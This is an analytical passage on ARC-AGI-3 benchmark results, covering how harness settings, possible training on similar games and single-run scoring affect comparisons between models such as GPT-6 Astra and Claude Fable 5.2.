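The highest scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and their standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The ARC Prize Foundation reworded the standard harness's instructions to invite models to carry notes forward around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The new wording is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 0.5% to 81.2%, but it makes small differences between early and late scores harder to interpret.

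The second harness grew out of a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI was surprised that a model able to finish long commercial video games scored only 7.8%, so it examined the records of Sol's play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. Some levels take people 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the agent finished it.

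OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises older history. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Those two scores come from different harnesses and different sets of games, so they can't show which model adapts better.

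The foundation then tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
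| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected scores with the Provider Adapter but affected them a great deal with the standard harness, though Astra did better there with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. It could also be chance, since each score comes from a single run.

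Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Low scores on this benchmark may therefore reflect a failure to understand a game more than wasted actions.

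Several published versions of these numbers need correcting. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made this mistake and gives the fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the live version gave 99.99%. These are close to the foundation's figures for maximum and high effort, so OpenAI probably switched from reporting one setting to reporting the other, but the foundation's figure is 99.9%, not 99.99%.

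Entrants in the competition build open-source systems specifically for these games. The final results came out on 4 December 2026. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. This score is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, because the competition uses the other 55 hidden games and Tufa Labs designed its system for the benchmark. At the halfway stage, Tufa Labs' entry used a fairly small open model that played by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026).

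### Should every model use the same harness?

The foundation originally tested every model with the same short instructions and no tools. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it, and argued that a future general AI shouldn't need special help with each new task. A common interface also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

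Its main evidence came from researchers it hired to build general harnesses using three of the public games. One harness, built at Duke University, lets a model search its complete history by running code. On a variant of the game TR87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, so the model could read the grids and send valid actions but needed help with strategy or memory. The same harness did not help on another game, BP35, where the score was 0% with or without it.

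The foundation concludes that specially built harnesses help on games their designers have seen and not on new ones, but the two examples don't establish this. TR87 isn't among the three games the foundation names as targets, so the harness may have helped on a game it wasn't built for. BP35 may have been too hard for Opus 4.6. The result does show that a score from one game, or a few chosen games, can't be used to judge a harness.

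OpenAI's argument concerns retained reasoning and compaction, which are general features of its own products and contain no advice about puzzle games. Its models learned to work with these features during training, and removing them tests a system that few customers would use. Retaining reasoning matters for adaptation because an agent in the room with two doors does worse if it can't remember which door it tried, however well it reasons. A model in the standard harness can still write notes to itself, but it may never have learned to write good ones if it trained with its reasoning intact.

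The standard harness is still reasonable because deciding what to write down is part of adapting to a new place, and a common interface tests that skill on equal terms. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but considered it acceptable if reports state the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores with labels. It treats the standard harness as a comparison of models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter as a test of what a model can do with the memory its developer designed.

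The choice of harness can change the ranking. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, and Gemini 4 Argon is a distant third. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra is first and all three are within three points. Someone choosing a system would care more about the Provider Adapter scores, but these are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish between the models.

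Some harnesses give the model extra tools. The ARC Prize Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to completing every level when run in a harness from Nvidia.

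Some of the highest scores from specialised harnesses come from the public games alone. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. They ran every game with one model, used a second model to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. Keeping the higher score can only raise the result, and part of the increase may be luck. To show that the public games also allow a much simpler route to a perfect score, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

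### Similar games in the training data

Keeping games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles of the same type, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, a new one will usually resemble something from training, so the model needs to adapt less.

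Some of the evidence for exposure comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The earlier puzzles represent colours by numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. It had evidently learned the format from its training data. This doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, or how much familiarity with the format raised its score.

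For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, with little overlap in their mechanics. It requires companies to agree not to retain data from the tests. Among commercial models, it tests only those from companies with monthly revenue above $10 million, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has less reason to build a model for one benchmark. None of these measures shows whether a developer trained its model on invented games in the same style. The published scores therefore can't show whether the jump from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, with the standard harness, came from a better general ability to learn, practice on similar games, or both.

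Such practice is defensible if the score is meant to show how well a system will handle games of this type. The human testers had presumably played video games too, and AdA learned to adapt by training on billions of related tasks. The practice is harder to defend if the score is used to predict how the system would adapt to something quite different, such as an unfamiliar piece of laboratory equipment.

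The foundation also watches the difference between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking difference could mean that the hidden games have leaked. This check has become hard to use. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's standard scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder. Once a model scores close to 100% on both sets, the difference is small whether or not anything has leaked. One prizewinner at the halfway stage of the competition also found that scores on the public games were a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones.

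A more informative test, run soon after a model's release, would use new human baselines and new games from designers who had not worked on the old ones. If the model did equally well, practice on games in the original style would be a less likely explanation for its performance.

### One run for each score

Each official score comes from a single run, and ARC Prize states that it does not average over runs. This is understandable, since the 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra in the table cost about $359,000 at list prices. Even the cheapest exceeded the testing policy's current limit of $10,000 per run, and ARC Prize still states in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the leaderboard shows only systems below that amount.

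The scores therefore include no direct measure of how much a second run would differ, but the number of games can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on the uncertainty. For an average of 62.7%, individual game scores vary most if every game scores either 0% or 100%, which gives a standard deviation of about 48 points. With 55 games, the standard error is 48/√55, or about 6.5 points, and the 95% interval is about ±13 points. This calculation treats the games as a random sample of similar games and includes chance variation in a single run. The true interval is probably narrower, because many games will score between 0% and 100%.

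Even with the widest interval, GPT-6 Astra clearly did better than GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard harness, but it is unclear whether maximum effort (62.7%) was really better than extra high effort (59.3%). Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is also uncertain, because the interval for that lead could be as wide as ±16 points if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The models played the same games, however, so comparing them game by game would probably give a narrower interval. The foundation publishes replays of individual games, which should make this comparison possible.

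Choosing the best of several settings adds a further bias, as with the best of ten checkpoints. The widely quoted 99.9% is the highest of six scores with the Provider Adapter, and the other five range from 96.7% to 98.6%. The bias can't be large here because all six scores are near the maximum. It could matter more with the standard harness, where scores are far from the maximum.

To estimate how much a game's score varies by chance, the foundation could rerun a random sample of ten games four more times each. This would be cheaper than repeating every test five times. At about $342 per game, the average cost of GPT-6 Astra's high-effort run with the Provider Adapter, the 40 extra plays would cost roughly $13,700. Repeating the human baseline with new people would be far cheaper, since a human tester received about $13 per game before bonuses.
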